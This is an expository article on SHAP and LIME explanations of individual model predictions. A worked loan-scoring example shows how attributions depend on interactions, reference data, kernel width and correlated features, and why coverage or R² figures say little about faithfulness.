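# SHAP and LIME explanations of individual predictions: what measures of explanation coverage do and do not show

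## What an explanation of one prediction claims

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Each takes one prediction, such as a lender's risk score for one applicant, and returns a number for each of the model's inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Engineers use such methods to debug models. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) also lists uses in medicine, in advising people after a refusal, and in detecting discrimination.

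A predictive model is a function fitted to past cases. It takes a set of input features (facts about a case, coded as numbers) and returns a score, which the organisation running it usually turns into a decision by applying a cut-off. Some models are small enough to read. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) fitted a single decision tree to predict household income from a US social survey, and four sentences of the form "if this and this, then that income" describe it completely. They also fitted an ensemble, which adds up the outputs of 500 trees, each six questions deep. Describing it the same way takes 32,000 sentences. On new data, the ensemble accounts for 55% of the variation in income, against 28% for the single tree. A neural network is no easier to read, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights,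 and usually no single weight corresponds to anything a loan officer would recognise.

Waiting longer would not obviously help. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), Bassan, Amir and colleagues proved that generating explanations for ensembles is computationally intractable even when every member is small, assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. The result does not apply to ensembles of only a few trees. Sometimes a smaller model is better. Liu and colleagues extracted ten rules from their 500 trees and kept most of the accuracy, at 50%.

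Where the organisation keeps the large model, it needs a post-hoc explanation: an account of the model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. Lundberg and Lee put the reason neatly. A simple model is its own best explanation, and a complex one needs a simpler "explanation model" to stand in for it. SHAP and LIME both use a stand-in of the same form,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i,$$

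where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_0$ is a starting value, and $\phi_i$ is the number that the explanation gives to feature $i$. An explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in one prediction is a feature attribution. It is also a local explanation, because it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn against sliding from one to the other, since a feature that matters a great deal overall may not matter in the case at hand.

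### The loan model

A made-up loan model with three yes-or-no inputs is enough to show most of the difficulties. A is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, B is 1 if the applicant has high debt, and C is 1 if the applicant has a short credit history. The risk score is

$$\text{score} = 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB,$$

and the lender denies every application that scores above 40. C does not appear in the formula, so the eight possible applicants share four scores.

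| Missed payment (A) | High debt (B) | Score, whatever C is | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | deny |

Take an applicant with A = B = C = 1. The score is 70 and the lender refuses the loan. Why 70?

Every applicant starts at 10, the term for the missed payment adds 20, and the term for the debt adds 10, which accounts for 40 of the 70 points. The other 30 come from the term 30AB, which is zero unless both marks are present, and nothing in the formula assigns it to either of them. If the marks are added to a clean record one at a time, the amount each appears to add depends on the order, and both orders describe the function correctly. If the missed payment comes first, the score goes from 10 to 30 and then to 70, so the payment appears to add 20 and the debt 40. If the debt comes first, the score goes from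 10 to 20 and then to 70, so the debt appears to add 10 and the payment 50.

Anyone who divides up a joint result faces this problem. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) contrasts it with the easy case of a company whose independent divisions each earn their own profit, where attribution just means reading off the amounts. Attribution is harder when two features achieve nothing separately but a lot together, and intuition then favours an equal split. SHAP also splits the loan model's 30 equally, giving 35 for the missed payment, 25 for the debt and 0 for the short history, on top of the starting 10. (A variant in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports the interaction separately but still credits half of it to each feature.) This convention is reasonable, but the loan model's formula would be the same under any other.

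The numbers also depend on which applicant is used for comparison. The 35 and 25 divide up the difference from an applicant with a clean record, who scores 10. If the comparison is instead with someone who has missed a payment but has little debt, who scores 30, the whole gap of 40 is attributed to the debt, because nothing else in the formula differs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the product $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Compared with (0, 0), each factor gets half of the difference, and compared with (1, 0), the second factor gets all of it. The paper treats both attributions as valid because they answer different questions. The input or inputs used for comparison are called the reference data. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) holds that an attribution explains a prediction only in contrast to such reference inputs.

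### Three readings of a list of weights

Suppose the refused applicant receives this list: missed payment 35, high debt 25, short history 0. A reader could interpret it in at least three ways.

The explanation may describe how the score divides among the features. The arithmetic supports this reading, since 10 + 35 + 25 + 0 = 70, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines the attribution problem as distributing a prediction score over the features. The paper also describes the result as how influential a feature was in the decision on a specific loan applicant. The word "influential" is a problem because most people will take it to mean something about what would have happened if the feature had been different.

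A second reader takes the list as a forecast of what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant who reads it this way will subtract 25 from 70, conclude that clearing the debt would leave a score of 45, and give up on that route because 45 is still above the cut-off. In fact, the score would fall to 30 and the lender would approve the loan. Removing the missed payment instead would lower the score by 50, to 20, although the list gives that feature only 35. No list that adds up to the gap between this applicant and a clean record can show both effects, because the gap is 60 and the effects, 40 and 50, add up to 90. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives a simpler example. For $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, with every input at 1 and a reference of 0, the three features get equal shares, although changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ has twice the effect of changing $X_1$.

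The forecast would be right for an additive model, which is a sum of terms that each use one feature. Günther and colleagues make additivity the condition for reading SHAP values as effects, and they show a heart-disease model where the SHAP values for age rise across similar patients while the predicted risk for the patient being explained falls with age. The applicant cannot tell from the list whether the lender's model is additive. A different lender might use the score 10 + 35A + 25B, which also gives this applicant a score of 70 and SHAP values of 35, 25 and 0. At that lender, clearing the debt would leave a score of 45 and a refusal, as forecast.

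A third reader takes the list as an account of how the model computes its score. A programmer could write the loan model as the formula above, as a lookup table with four rows, or as a tree that checks the debt first. All three return the same scores for the same applicants, so LIME and the versions of SHAP that only query the model cannot distinguish them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that some tests of explanations rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is false for the loan model, at least if "reason" refers to the steps of the computation.

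Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an attribution is a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset, and that one should ask which specific question it can be used to answer before calling it an explanation. They doubt that this is settled for attributions. The various methods are all meant to find the "important" features but return very different lists, so they cannot all be formalising the same idea of importance.

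Karimi (2026), in *Position*, disagrees about the source of the disorder. Karimi treats questions about data, models and decisions as causal questions, each with a correct answer that follows from the causal model of the relevant system. This seems right for the forecast reading, particularly once the question moves from the score to the applicant's life, where someone who clears a debt in a hurry may miss a payment elsewhere. It helps less with dividing the score. We know the loan model's complete mechanism, including every coefficient, but this still doesn't determine which feature the 30 belongs to.

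### Faithful, plausible and stable explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two easily confused properties of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. For methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs, faithfulness has a somewhat narrower practical meaning, which is how accurately the explanation represents the model's behaviour on the input in question. Any explanation simpler than the model loses some information, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

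Suppose the lender's letter gives the short credit history as the main reason for the refusal, even though C is not in the formula and changing it from 1 to 0 leaves the score at 70. Hardly anyone reading the letter would object, because the applicant does have a short history and lenders are known to worry about that. An applicant who believes the letter might wait two years for the history to lengthen, leave the debt as it is, and be refused again. The letter is plausible but unfaithful to the model, which Jacovi and Goldberg regard as possibly the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction.

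Asking people whether an explanation looks right will not catch the error, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations than without them is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

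Stability is how little an explanation changes when nothing relevant has changed. LIME relies on random samples, so its rankings can vary between runs. If it ranks the debt first in one run and the missed payment first in another, for the same applicant and the same model, at least one of the rankings is wrong. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the ranking is right, because a procedure that gives "short credit history" as the explanation for everybody is also perfectly stable.

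### A lender reports 98%

If an organisation reports that 98% of its 50,000 decisions carry a SHAP or LIME explanation, then 49,000 of the files contain a list of features and numbers, and 1,000 do not. A list computed against last year's version of the model counts towards the 98% just as a correct one does. "Coverage" can also refer to other quantities, such as the share of cases to which a rule applies, so a reader needs to check what the figure measures before interpreting its size.

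A developer can use explanations to find faults in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. One explanation was enough to raise this suspicion, which a developer can confirm by changing the data and retraining. For finding faults, a few faithful explanations of well-chosen cases are more useful than 49,000 unread ones.

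An auditor often has to judge whether somebody else's model treats groups of people fairly. Bordt and colleagues advise against using attributions for this at all, because a classifier can be unfair even when a protected characteristic has an attribution of zero, and direct measures of fairness already exist. A recent experiment supports their advice. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a classifier on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty did not change the disparities between demographic groups, but in all five training runs it worsened the SHAP explanations' results on a test of faithfulness (whether the top-ranked words alone reproduce the prediction). An auditor who used the explanations to measure fairness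 would have wrongly concluded that it had changed.

Auditors also need explanations that rule something out. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that an explanation can be correct, and therefore faithful and stable, and still be trivial. They call an explanation informative only if the set of models consistent with it is less complex than the set consistent with the prediction alone. They prove that, by this standard, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. An auditor therefore needs to know something about the model's complexity before the explanations are of much use, and a delivery rate doesn't measure that complexity.

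The affected person usually has one decision to deal with and no access to the model. The law may entitle them to reasons, but they tend to have a narrower, practical question. In Günther and colleagues' example, a loan applicant wants to know whether earning more would be enough to get the loan. This question is about the effect of a change, and the applicant cannot tell whether the list in the letter can answer it. Günther and colleagues think the provider, who can query the model, should state with each explanation which conclusions it supports.

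## Computing a LIME explanation

LIME explains a prediction by making altered copies of the input, collecting the model's scores for them, and fitting a linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. The formula is a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates a complex one, and it only has to approximate the model near the original input. LIME queries the model a few thousand times but needs no access to its internals.

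### The 2016 algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues first translate the input into a form that people can read. An image classifier may work on three colour values for every pixel, and a text classifier on long vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. LIME's explanation instead uses one binary value for each word of the text or patch of the image, with 1 meaning present and 0 meaning absent. The original input $x$ becomes a row of ones, $x'$. An altered copy is a row $z'$ in which some of the ones have become zeros. The model does not accept $z'$ as input, so LIME converts it back into an ordinary input $z$, for instance by deleting the words marked 0, and runs the model on $z$ to get $f(z)$. For a classifier, $f(z)$ is the probability of one class.

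To make a copy, the algorithm draws at random how many features to leave on, and then which ones. A function known as the kernel gives each copy a weight:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The original has distance 0, so its weight is 1. With a small $\sigma$ the weights drop quickly with distance, and with a very large $\sigma$ all copies count about equally.

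The explanation is the surrogate $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2}_{\text{local loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Omega(g)}_{\text{penalty}}$$

LIME chooses $g$ from a family of simple models, in practice linear formulas. The local loss is the weighted sum, over all the copies, of the squared difference between the model's and the surrogate's outputs. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. For linear formulas, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if at most $K$ features have non-zero coefficients and to infinity otherwise, so $K$ is the maximum length of the list that the user sees.

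Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so the algorithm instead selects $K$ features with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes the coefficients of weak features to zero. It then refits the coefficients of the selected features by weighted least squares. Limiting the explanation to $K$ features can leave out an important one. With $K = 1$, an explanation of the loan refusal would keep the missed payment and drop the debt, although clearing the debt would be enough to get the loan.

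### The loan refusal worked by hand

The loan model has only three features, so we can use all eight on/off combinations instead of sampling. Turning a feature off means changing it from 1 to 0, for example removing the missed payment. We also leave out the penalty, so all three features stay in the explanation.

The missed payment adds 50 points with high debt and 20 without it, but a linear formula can give it only one coefficient. Least squares sets that coefficient to a weighted average of the two, which is 35 if all eight combinations have equal weight. High debt then gets 25, the average of 40 and 10. The short credit history gets 0.

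Now suppose that each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight. (This happens at a width of about 1.2 if $D$ is the straight-line distance between the rows of switches, because $D^2$ is then the number of switches that are off.) Copies that still have the debt count twice as much as copies without it, so the missed payment's coefficient becomes (2 × 50 + 20)/3 = 40. The debt's coefficient becomes 30. As the kernel narrows further, the coefficients approach 50 and 40.

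| Missed payment | High debt | Model's score | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, weight halves | Surrogate, very narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 70 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 70 |
| on | off | 30 | 37.5 | 36.7 | 30 |
| off | on | 20 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 20 |
| off | off | 10 | 2.5 | −3.3 | −20 |

Every column uses the same model and applicant but a different width. A lender could truthfully report 35 and 25, or 40 and 30, or nearly 50 and 40, as the LIME explanation of this refusal.

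The surrogate also may not reproduce the score it explains, which matters if anyone subtracts the listed values from a score. With equal weights, it gives the applicant 62.5. Subtracting the debt's 25 from the real score wrongly predicts a refusal, but subtracting it from the surrogate's 62.5 leaves 37.5, an approval, which happens to be the right decision. With the very narrow kernel, the surrogate's values of 50 and 40 exactly match how much the real score falls when either mark is removed, but the surrogate gives an applicant with a clean record a score of −20.

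The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's weighted squared error to that of the best constant prediction. It is 0.89 with equal weights and 0.93 when the weight halves, and it approaches 1 as the kernel narrows.

### Choosing the width

In this example, $R^2$ rises almost automatically as the kernel narrows, so the rise is little evidence that a narrower kernel is better. A very narrow kernel leaves only the original and the copies with one feature switched off, which makes four points for three features. A linear formula with three coefficients and a starting value can pass through any four such points, whatever the model does elsewhere.

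Narrow kernels also cause problems in the software. *s-LIME* (2022) describes a "paradox of small bandwidth" in which a width of 0.1 produced all-zero coefficients for a model trained on wine data. The standard package adds a small fixed penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression). This penalty hardly matters at ordinary widths, but when the weights of all the altered copies are tiny, it outweighs the weighted fitting errors and pushes every coefficient to zero. The hand calculation has no such penalty, so its coefficients went to 50 and 40 instead.

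*OptiLIME* (2020) also found, on a toy dataset, that as the width grew, $R^2$ fell and repeated runs agreed more, so a user cannot maximise both by changing the width. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that smaller widths recovered the structure of its simulated data more clearly, but that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing a width when the structure is unknown, as it is whenever LIME is needed.

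Most users probably keep the default kernel width. The LIME package's documentation gives it as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which is about 1.3 for the loan model and would be the same for any other model with as many columns. The package's kernel also has an extra 2 in the denominator of the exponent, so each switched-off feature multiplies the weight by about 0.74. If each switch is on half the time, the coefficients would be about 37 and 27.

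### Tables, text and images

The package differs from the 2016 description in several ways. It offers Lasso only as an option. By default, if the user asks for at most six features, it adds them one at a time (forward selection). Otherwise it fits a model to all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. The package's choices about what "off" means matter more, and they differ by type of data.

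In a table, switching a feature off means replacing its value with a draw from the training data. For a yes-or-no column, the package draws each value as often as it occurs in that data. Suppose 10% of past applicants had missed a payment and 40% had high debt. Few of the copies then have a missed payment, so few show the large effect of debt, which appears only alongside a missed payment. At the default width, the coefficients are about 34 for the payment and 14 for the debt, compared with 37 and 27 before. The lender's formula and the applicant are unchanged, but the debt coefficient falls by about half because missed payments are rare in the training data.

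The package cuts numerical columns into quartiles, four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training data. The switch for income is on if a copy's income falls in the applicant's range, and the package then draws a value from within the range. This gives readable explanations such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000". Distance is the number of columns in which the range differs, so an income slightly over the boundary is as far away as an enormous one. The package also draws each column separately. Even if age and length of credit history are correlated in the data, the copies will include 20-year-olds with 30 years of credit, and the surrogate has to fit whatever the model returns for them.

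For text, the package deletes every occurrence of the chosen words. According to Mardaoui and Garreau's *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), it picks a number between one and the count of distinct words, then deletes that many at random, which removes about half of them on average. By their formula for the default weights, a review missing half its distinct words still carries half the weight of the intact review. The explanation of a film review therefore depends heavily on how the classifier handles incoherent text. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width for text and are critical of the default. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Deleting all occurrences at once also hides any effect of a word's position, and the documentation tells users to change this setting if their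 classifier uses word order.

For an image, the package first divides the pixels into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. It switches a patch off by painting it over, by default with the patch's own average colour. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) point out that this barely changes a patch that was already nearly uniform, such as clear sky, so the patch can get a coefficient near zero even if the model relies on it. The coefficients also depend on how the image is divided. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is lit and 0 otherwise. When the shape falls across $p$ superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. A shape inside one patch therefore gives that patch a coefficient of about 1, while a shape spread over three patches gives each about 1/4, which adds up to 3/4 of the output.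 With six patches, each coefficient is only about 1/32, and other parts of a busy image could easily outrank them.

### What the theory proves

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) tested whether LIME correctly explains linear models, for which the correct answer is not in dispute. They analysed a simplified version of LIME for tables, which measures distance between the actual feature values instead of the switches, and derived the coefficients it approaches as the number of samples grows.

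Each coefficient is proportional to the rate at which the model's output changes with that feature, so a feature that the model ignores gets zero. But the constant of proportionality varies between features and depends on the width. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight more inputs that it ignores, a width of 1 gives coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient is zero but the first is not. Garreau and von Luxburg give a formula for the width at which this happens. Such a width exists for any feature whose value is farther from the average than the midpoint of its range. They also prove that the surrogate's value at the explained input generally differs from the model's, however many samples one takes.

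How much of this carries over to the software that people use? Garreau and von Luxburg's follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the default version, and covers any model with bounded outputs. If the kernel is wide and every feature has $p$ equally likely ranges, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ stays in its range}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr),$$

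where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the copies. The hand calculation for the loan is a case of this with $p = 2$. The average score is 50 with the missed payment and 32.5 overall, and twice the difference is 35. The paper also proves that a feature the model ignores gets zero, apart from sampling noise, whatever the rest of the model looks like. The zero for the short credit history was therefore no accident. Among everything known about LIME's coefficients, this is probably the most useful guarantee for an applicant.

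The vanishing width occurs only in the simplified version. Under the defaults, LIME's coefficients for a linear model don't depend on the width, but they do depend on the number of ranges. For example, if a feature's values spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input is near 0, then with five ranges the input falls in the middle one. The average of that range is the same as the average of the other four, so the coefficient is about zero however strongly the model uses the feature. With four ranges there is no middle range, and the coefficient is no longer near zero. Garreau and von Luxburg count this as a defect. If the feature is income, a reader who sees "income: 0" will wrongly take it to mean that the model ignores income, though the zero could be defended as a correct answer to how a middling income compares with everyone else's.

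For non-linear models the width matters again, and can even reverse the sign of a coefficient, as it did for one feature of a model of wine quality. Inputs within the same set of ranges also get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, even if the model treats them differently. LIME can also give a feature a large coefficient where the model's output is flat. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on a function that was flat except for one bump. At points far from the bump but level with it along one axis, LIME still gave that axis a large coefficient, because some of the copies varied enough along the other axis to land on the bump. They expect such artifacts to be less visible with many features, where these alignments are rarer.

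A wide kernel, such as LIME's default for tabular data, is a reasonable choice for getting stable coefficients. But it averages over most of the data, so the explanation only loosely describes how the model treats cases similar to the applicant whose prediction is being explained.

### Local fidelity

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the model's outputs on the weighted samples around the input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider it the minimum requirement for a meaningful explanation, and the package returns an $R^2$ with each explanation. Papers commonly draw strong conclusions from this figure. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) explains models of energy use and equipment faults. It averages $R^2$ over its test cases and takes a high value to show that the coefficients represent the model's local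 behaviour well. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) likewise treats high fidelity as a sign that an explanation is trustworthy.

The loan example supports only part of this. A low $R^2$ is a good reason to distrust the coefficients, since they belong to a formula that doesn't fit. An $R^2$ of 0.89 would pass most reviews, but a high value is compatible with coefficients of 35 and 25 and also with 40 and 30, and it doesn't reveal the 30-point interaction.

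Ribeiro and colleagues noted that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the fit on the samples and showing it to the user, and $R^2$ is the right tool for this. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, traces poor fidelity both to surrogates that are too simple and to samples that miss the relevant part of the model's behaviour, so the user can't tell from a low $R^2$ which to fix. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) changed both, drawing samples from a ball around the input and fitting a non-linear surrogate. At LIME's default width, this matched the classifiers more closely than LIME did on diabetes and wine data. However, a non-linear surrogate has no single coefficient per feature to put in a letter.

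The other limit is that the on/off switches cannot express some kinds of model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no patch is responsible for the label, and an explanation made of patches can't convey that. Local fidelity is a poor way to detect this problem. If each greyed-out patch makes the picture a little less sepia and the model a little less confident, a linear formula over patches could fit the samples very well. The user would then see a high $R^2$ and five highlighted patches that don't explain the label.

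## Computing SHAP values and choosing the comparison

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a reference score among the features. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the score, and averages those changes over all possible orders. Comparing the refused applicant with a clean record gives the 35, 25 and 0 points seen earlier. The 35 is the average of the 20 and 50 points that the missed payment can add.

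The SHAP calculation needs scores for applicants using only some of their features, but the model cannot run with missing values. Whoever computes the explanation has to choose values to fill in, and this choice can change which feature ranks highest. Sarpong and Commey think it is often the most consequential choice in the method.

### The Shapley formula

Write $N$ for the set of all $M$ features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The rule that supplies $v$ is the value function. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

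$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the amount that feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already included. The fraction in front is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. With three features, this fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each set of one feature, and 1/3 for the set of two. The missed payment adds 20 to the empty set, 20 to the short history, 50 to the debt, and 50 to the debt and the short history together. The weighted total is 35.

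The formula comes from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Lundberg and Lee justify its use on models by three properties. Local accuracy means that the starting value plus all the SHAP values equals the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the explained input gets a SHAP value of zero. In practice, this covers any feature whose value is the same in the input and in the reference. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its SHAP value in the first model must not be lower than in the second.

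*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* shows that an older method, due to Saabas, violates consistency. The paper's first model gives a patient a risk of 80 for fever and cough together and 0 otherwise. The second model adds 10 for anyone with a cough. Each combination of symptoms is equally common. Saabas's method follows the patient's path down the decision tree and credits each symptom with the change in average risk at its split. The first tree splits on fever and then on cough, so for a patient with both, the average goes from 20 to 40 to 80. Fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. The second tree splits on cough first, so the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, and cough gets only 25. Cough's credit falls even though it has a larger effect in the second model. SHAP averages over both orders, and its value for cough rises from 30 to 35.

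### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley's formula is the only one with all three properties. The reason is easier to see from Shapley's own theorem, and Sarpong and Commey set out its conditions. The shares must add up to the total, a feature that never adds anything must get nothing, interchangeable features must get equal shares, and when two games are added together, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares in the two games.

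Compared with a clean record, the loan score breaks into three pieces: 20 points that need only the missed payment, 10 that need only the debt, and 30 that need both. The debt adds nothing to the first piece, so the missed payment gets all 20 points. The debt gets all 10 points of the second piece for the same reason. In the third piece the two are interchangeable, so each gets 15. The totals are 35 for the missed payment and 25 for the debt, and the four conditions allow no other split. The same is true of every value function, because each one breaks into pieces of this kind.

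But the theorem assumes a fixed value function $v$, which Lundberg and Lee acknowledge when they state the result for a given way of turning "present" and "absent" into model inputs. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* shows that the many ways of applying the formula to models give very different numbers, and concludes that the uniqueness result is meaningless. That goes a little too far, because once $v$ is fixed, the theorem does rule out giving the whole 30 to whichever mark a lender considers more serious. But it doesn't help in choosing $v$, so the claim that "SHAP is the unique fair attribution" does not justify any particular list of numbers.

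### Reference applicants

The simplest value function takes the missing values from one reference applicant. If the reference is the clean record (0,0,0) and only the debt is known, the model runs on (0,1,0) and returns 20. If the reference is an applicant who also has high debt, (0,1,0), the two applicants do not differ in debt, so debt gets a SHAP value of 0 and the missed payment gets the whole gap of 50 between the model's outputs for them.

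Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment and half have high debt, independently of each other. Suppose also that the applicants with a short credit history are exactly those who have missed a payment. This gives four equally common kinds of applicant, and each can serve as the reference.

| Reference applicant (A, B, C) | Reference score | Missed payment | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
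| (0,0,0) | 10 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 32.5 | 21.25 | 16.25 | 0 |

The last row is also the result of filling the blanks from all four applicants in turn and averaging the model's scores before applying the formula. This is the marginal value function,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

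where $x_S$ holds the known values of the applicant and $X_{\bar S}$ holds the remaining values, taken from a random row of the reference data. Many papers call it interventional.

SHAP values averaged over several references may not match the values for any one of them. A lender that used only the first two rows as references would report 42.5, 12.5 and 0, starting from an average score of 15. The 12.5 for debt is the average of 25 points relative to one of these people and 0 relative to the other, but a reader couldn't recover either figure from the average alone.

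Averaging also gives common marks small SHAP values. Suppose a lender adds 20 points for each of two marks, one that 90% of applicants have and one that 10% have. An applicant with both gets a SHAP value of 2 for the common mark and 18 for the rare one, although removing either would lower the score by 20. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* treats such a case as a failure of symmetry, because the model handles the two features identically. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, find the result sensible, since a value far from the average does more to explain why a prediction differs from the average. Their reading fits what SHAP measures, but an applicant deciding what to fix needs to know how much removing each mark would lower the score.

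### Correlated features

The marginal value function ignores one thing that the known facts reveal. If everybody with a short history has also missed a payment, then learning that an applicant has a short history settles what belongs in the blank for payments. The conditional value function uses this information:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The conditional value function, also called observational, is the average score of the people who share the applicant's known values. It equals the marginal value function when the features are independent, but the two can give very different SHAP values when they are not.

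The average score is 32.5 across the four kinds of applicant in the table and 50 among those with a short history. When the short history comes first, it therefore adds 17.5 under the conditional choice. If the missed payment comes later, it adds nothing, because the short history already implies it. Averaging over the six orders gives the following values.

| Value function | Missed payment | High debt | Short history |
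|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 21.25 | 16.25 | 0 |
| Conditional | 10 | 17.5 | 10 |

Under the conditional choice, the debt becomes the top feature, and an input that the model doesn't use gets as much credit as the missed payment. The debt's value also rises slightly. The debt adds 12.5 if it comes first and 20 if it comes after either of the other two features. Because two features carry the same information, the debt comes first in a third of the orders instead of half. A duplicate column in the lender's data can therefore change the ranking, even if the model doesn't use that column.

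Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional value function. Because this function is hard to compute, they approximate it by assuming that the features are independent, which reduces it to the marginal value function. As a result, for some years much of the software computed SHAP values with the marginal function, although the theory defined them with the conditional one.

Janzing and colleagues think the software was right. They distinguish an applicant's real attributes from the numbers that enter the computer. The real attributes may influence one another in complicated ways, but each number affects the output only through the model. To find the effect of one number, we should set it to the applicant's value and let the others vary as they naturally do, without adjusting them to match. This gives the marginal value function, and it requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.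 (It also says nothing about what else would change if the applicant actually cleared the debt.)

The main example from Janzing and colleagues is the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always agree. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional SHAP gives each input 0.25, although the model never uses $x_2$. The formula still gives zero to features that add nothing to the value function, but $x_2$ adds something to the conditional value function because it reveals $x_1$. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with more accurate estimates of the conditional average.

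*The many Shapley values for model explanation* found the same problem on real data. Its linear model of diabetes progression, fitted on records from 442 patients, used only three of ten inputs, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero values to the other seven. The paper notes that this could mislead a fairness audit, because a characteristic that the model correctly ignores would appear to influence its predictions.

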